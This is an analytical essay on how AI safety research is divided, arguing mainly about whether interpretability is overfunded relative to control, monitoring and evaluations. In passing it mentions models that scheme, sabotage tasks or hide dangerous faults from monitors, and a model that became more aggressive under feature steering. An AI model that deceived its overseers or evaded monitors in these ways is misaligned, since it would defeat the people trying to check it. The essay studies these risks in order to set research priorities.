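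*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. It counted 2,328 as AI safety papers, and interpretability was the largest area among them.

| Area | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
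| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |

The count leaves out the reports, preprints and blog posts in which much safety research appears, so it understates areas whose researchers rarely publish at conferences. Most of the papers came from outside the organisations that argue about priorities. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 that the researchers could check, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on their list. If a safety funder stopped supporting interpretability, the number of papers might therefore change little.

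In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) categorized 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They found that research at leading AI companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Interpretability's large share of conference papers may therefore be a poor guide to what companies do.

If each doubling of a field adds the same value, McAleese's figures imply that interpretability must be about 11 times as valuable as control at the same size for an extra researcher to be worth as much in interpretability as in control. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the ratio to between seven and eight, while counting conference papers instead of researchers raises it to 73. All three ratios suggest that control is more neglected, but they differ too much to show how many people should move from interpretability to control.

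The debate over how much to invest in interpretability is also about how to divide a small safety staff. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the large AI company with the highest share, and less than 1% at the one with the lowest. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A company of 5,000 people with 3% in safety has 150 safety staff. Raising that share to 4% would add 50 people, while closing an interpretability team that made up a fifth of the 150 would free only 30 for other safety work.

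Funding is harder to break down by research area. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after the early successes with SAEs in 2023. Safety papers at conferences credited Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next most credited philanthropic funder 10 times, so Open Philanthropy's judgement about where extra money does most good can shape the field. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and said that proposals in some others would have to meet a high bar. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid the high-bar ones. A funder can turn down most new proposals in an area and still think the existing work there is valuable.

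### The case that interpretability gets too much

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote the best-known attack on the field's priorities, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that most of the goals people have for interpretability are probably easier to reach without it. He worried that it drew people away from more useful work, and thought this loss could be huge for researchers at large AI companies. He preferred benchmarks for dangerous abilities, demonstrations of risks, and technical work that helps governments regulate AI.

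Segerie also thought that too many junior researchers chose interpretability, though he was less sure that this was true of senior ones. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. An organiser of the latest ARENA programme objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to settle what people would do afterwards. Many participants had chosen interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. The objection makes the figures weaker evidence about careers, but the influence of those researchers supports Segerie's suspicion that people were entering the field for reasons other than its expected value.

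In a later review of his essay, Segerie was more optimistic about interpretability. SAEs had worked better than he expected, and he was impressed by methods that read or steer a model's representations. He also welcomed the wider range of subjects that training programmes now taught. But he stood by his priorities, and said he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. This is consistent with DeepMind's finding that SAEs were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests.

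*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) bases its case on the field's record, listing findings that caused excitement and then failed to hold up. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but its explanation fitted less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

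They also give a reason to expect such failures. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against relying on a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a narrow explanation of one fault, such as identifying the training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 reply in Russian.

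Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale down mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They would still look inside models, but they prefer to do it with representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. A funder who followed their advice might spend less on tracing circuits and more on other white-box methods. Their statement that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" dates from May 2025, before Anthropic and Google published their designs for probes on commercial models and before the Opus 4.6 audit. The probes fit their preferred approach, but the audit also relied on SAEs and an attribution graph.

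Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised a different problem in a comment on Nanda's 2025 argument about reliability. He wrote that the emphasis on interpretability as a safety strategy had dismayed him for years. He did not see how interpretability would much help a company use a model safely after learning that it is scheming, or convince other people that a model is deceptive. A company's leaders have more reason to halt a profitable product if they see it sabotage a task than if a researcher shows them an active feature.

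Internal evidence can still lead auditors to something that outsiders can check, such as a suspicious set of training examples or a prompt that reliably brings out the bad behaviour. It then helps build a persuasive case without having to be convincing by itself. Shlegeris's point counts most against research whose only product is an interpretation of activations.

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team, also told Wiblin that the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though he still thought it needed people. Both can be true, because the field can have work left to do even if the typical newcomer would do more good elsewhere.

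### The case for open-ended science

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Segerie that it makes little sense to demand a plan for impact from new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. Even so, he agreed that people were probably giving it too much weight, given Segerie's numbers.

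Segerie objected that this argument could justify almost any research. Someone still has to look at each programme's difficulties and compare it with the alternatives. Another commenter suggested that people who want a theory of deep learning should work on one directly and use interpretability to find out where it fails. Ngo doubted that the existing mathematical theories could connect neural networks to the structure of the real world, which he thought any complete theory would have to do.

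Ngo returned to the subject in 2025, citing Newton and Darwin to argue against DeepMind's turn to practical work. He said that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how intelligent agents reason and choose, were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether evaluations, training from human feedback and almost all governance work did good, harm or neither. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that practical work of this kind could backfire, like almost anything, but that he expected it to reduce the risk substantially overall.

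Much of their disagreement is therefore about the alternatives to interpretability, and more evidence that interpretability works would not settle it. Moving a researcher from interpretability to evaluations could be a gain if evaluations clearly reduce risk, but it is a loss if evaluations are worth nothing on average, however many people already work on interpretability.

Others argue that the field is too young to judge. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that AI models should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists are undaunted by their task. Goodfire adds that researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment, which biologists cannot do. It wants "radically more investment", and notes that other branches of AI advanced quickly once they grew. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it would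 gain from that investment. The field also may not grow as productively as computer vision did, because it largely lacks the clear measures of success that computer vision had.

### Subsidies with a deadline

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt was prepared to support a compromise he called industrial policy for the field, by analogy with governments that subsidise a young industry before it can compete. Funders would pay for interpretability research because it seemed promising, even before it beat other methods, but researchers would still have to compare it with those methods. He accepted that some very speculative bets are worth making without a clear plan. He worried about research that had neither a way to show improvement on a task nor a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful.

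Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a rough example of how this can work. Companies and universities supported SAE research for well over a year before DeepMind's team published the comparison with simple probes that led it to cut back its own SAE work. A funder could avoid some of this delay by choosing the task, the rival method and the date of the comparison before paying for the research.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls for more researchers, in both companies and universities, to take a practical approach "on the margin". This is advice about what an additional researcher should do, given how researchers now divide their time. If most of the field followed it, open-ended work would become neglected and the best advice might be the opposite. DeepMind's team can therefore agree with Ngo that open-ended work is valuable while disagreeing about whether the field has too little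 of it.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research change the comparison between quick and long-term work. According to Arb Research, company leaders have given dates from mid-2027 to 2035 for fully automated AI research. The earliest is only months away.

An invented example shows why the date matters. Suppose an ambitious project needs 20 person-years of work, and five people start on it now. At their current pace they would finish in four years, but after two years AI makes them ten times as productive. They have ten person-years of work left and now complete 50 a year, so they finish about ten weeks later. If nobody had started until AI was ready, the same team would have needed about 21 weeks from that point, so the first two years of work brought the result forward by only about ten weeks.

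On these figures, the five people should probably spend the two years on something that would be useful sooner. If the speed-up came after four years instead, they would finish before it arrived. Two funders who agree about everything else can therefore choose different projects because one expects fully automated research in 2027 and the other expects it in 2035.

Automated research also makes ambitious success more likely. If it raised the chance in the earlier example from 3% to 10%, and half of the successes still came too late, the ambitious project would be worth 2.5, about twice as much as the modest one. Goodfire was already using automated agents for interpretability research in 2025. Nanda has suggested that vast numbers of automated researchers could inspect every feature of an SAE in detail, but he expected that using those researchers to supervise other AI systems would be a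 higher priority.

The calculation assumes that people can trust the work of automated researchers, which is doubtful if those systems might be misaligned. People need methods for checking the first automated researchers before the research starts, so developing those methods cannot wait for the speed-up. This is a reason to invest in probes and audits that work on the next few models, even if they would fail on much more advanced ones.

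Automated researchers also need good measures of success. AI agents told to reduce the reconstruction error of SAEs could do so much faster than people did, and still learn just as little about what SAEs are good for. A team that expects automated research soon might therefore do more for the ambitious goal by designing tests that are hard to pass without real understanding than by pursuing that goal directly.

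### False confidence as a cost

Interpretability research can also do harm if people trust its results too much. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden fault, and a behavioural monitor would catch the fault half the time. The chance of an uncaught fault is then 5%. Adding an internal check that independently catches 30% of such faults lowers it to 3.5%. But if the developer drops the monitor because the internal check found nothing, the chance rises to 7%, higher than with the monitor alone. With these invented figures, adding the check increases the overall risk if the developer is more than about 43% likely to drop the monitor.

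This downside belongs in the expected-value comparison. A 10% chance of raising the risk by 3 points would lower the modest project's expected value from 1.2 points to 0.9. The reduction could be larger for the ambitious project because it aims to produce the most trusted results.

There is some evidence that people overestimate what interpretability has achieved. Segerie quotes Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, on the public reaction to Anthropic's work with SAEs, which led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved and AI models would be safe. At least one policy memo apparently went further and dismissed safety advocates as silly on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability was already solved. This shows that false confidence can enter political arguments, but not that it led any developer to weaken a safeguard.

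Researchers can misread their own results too. Nanda described to Wiblin an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered Rome. A company that mistook this kind of suppression for deletion might publish a model's weights believing it had removed the information needed to make a biological weapon.

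A plausible label can also lead a developer to the wrong repair. According to Astral Codex Ten, when Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model became more aggressive, because it had been using those features to recognise what it should not do. In one session that Anthropic described, suppressing a feature for unsafe code had the opposite effect. A developer could not have predicted the result from the labels and would have had to test the change.

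Segerie also raises the possibility of safety washing, in which safety research makes the development of dangerous systems look responsible. The concern applies to any safety research a company can advertise, but he thinks interpretability is especially exposed because people judge its achievements more generously than those of other fields. The evidence for this is mostly impressions, so the harm is hard to quantify.

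Black-box evidence can create false confidence too. Anthropic's first account of its July incidents, for example, relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Interpretability has also reduced false confidence, as when steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on the honeypot tests less reassuring. Funders can limit the harm from false confidence by paying to measure the tools' errors as well as to build the tools. A developer who knows that a check misses 70% of planted faults has less reason to drop the monitor than one who knows only that the check found nothing.
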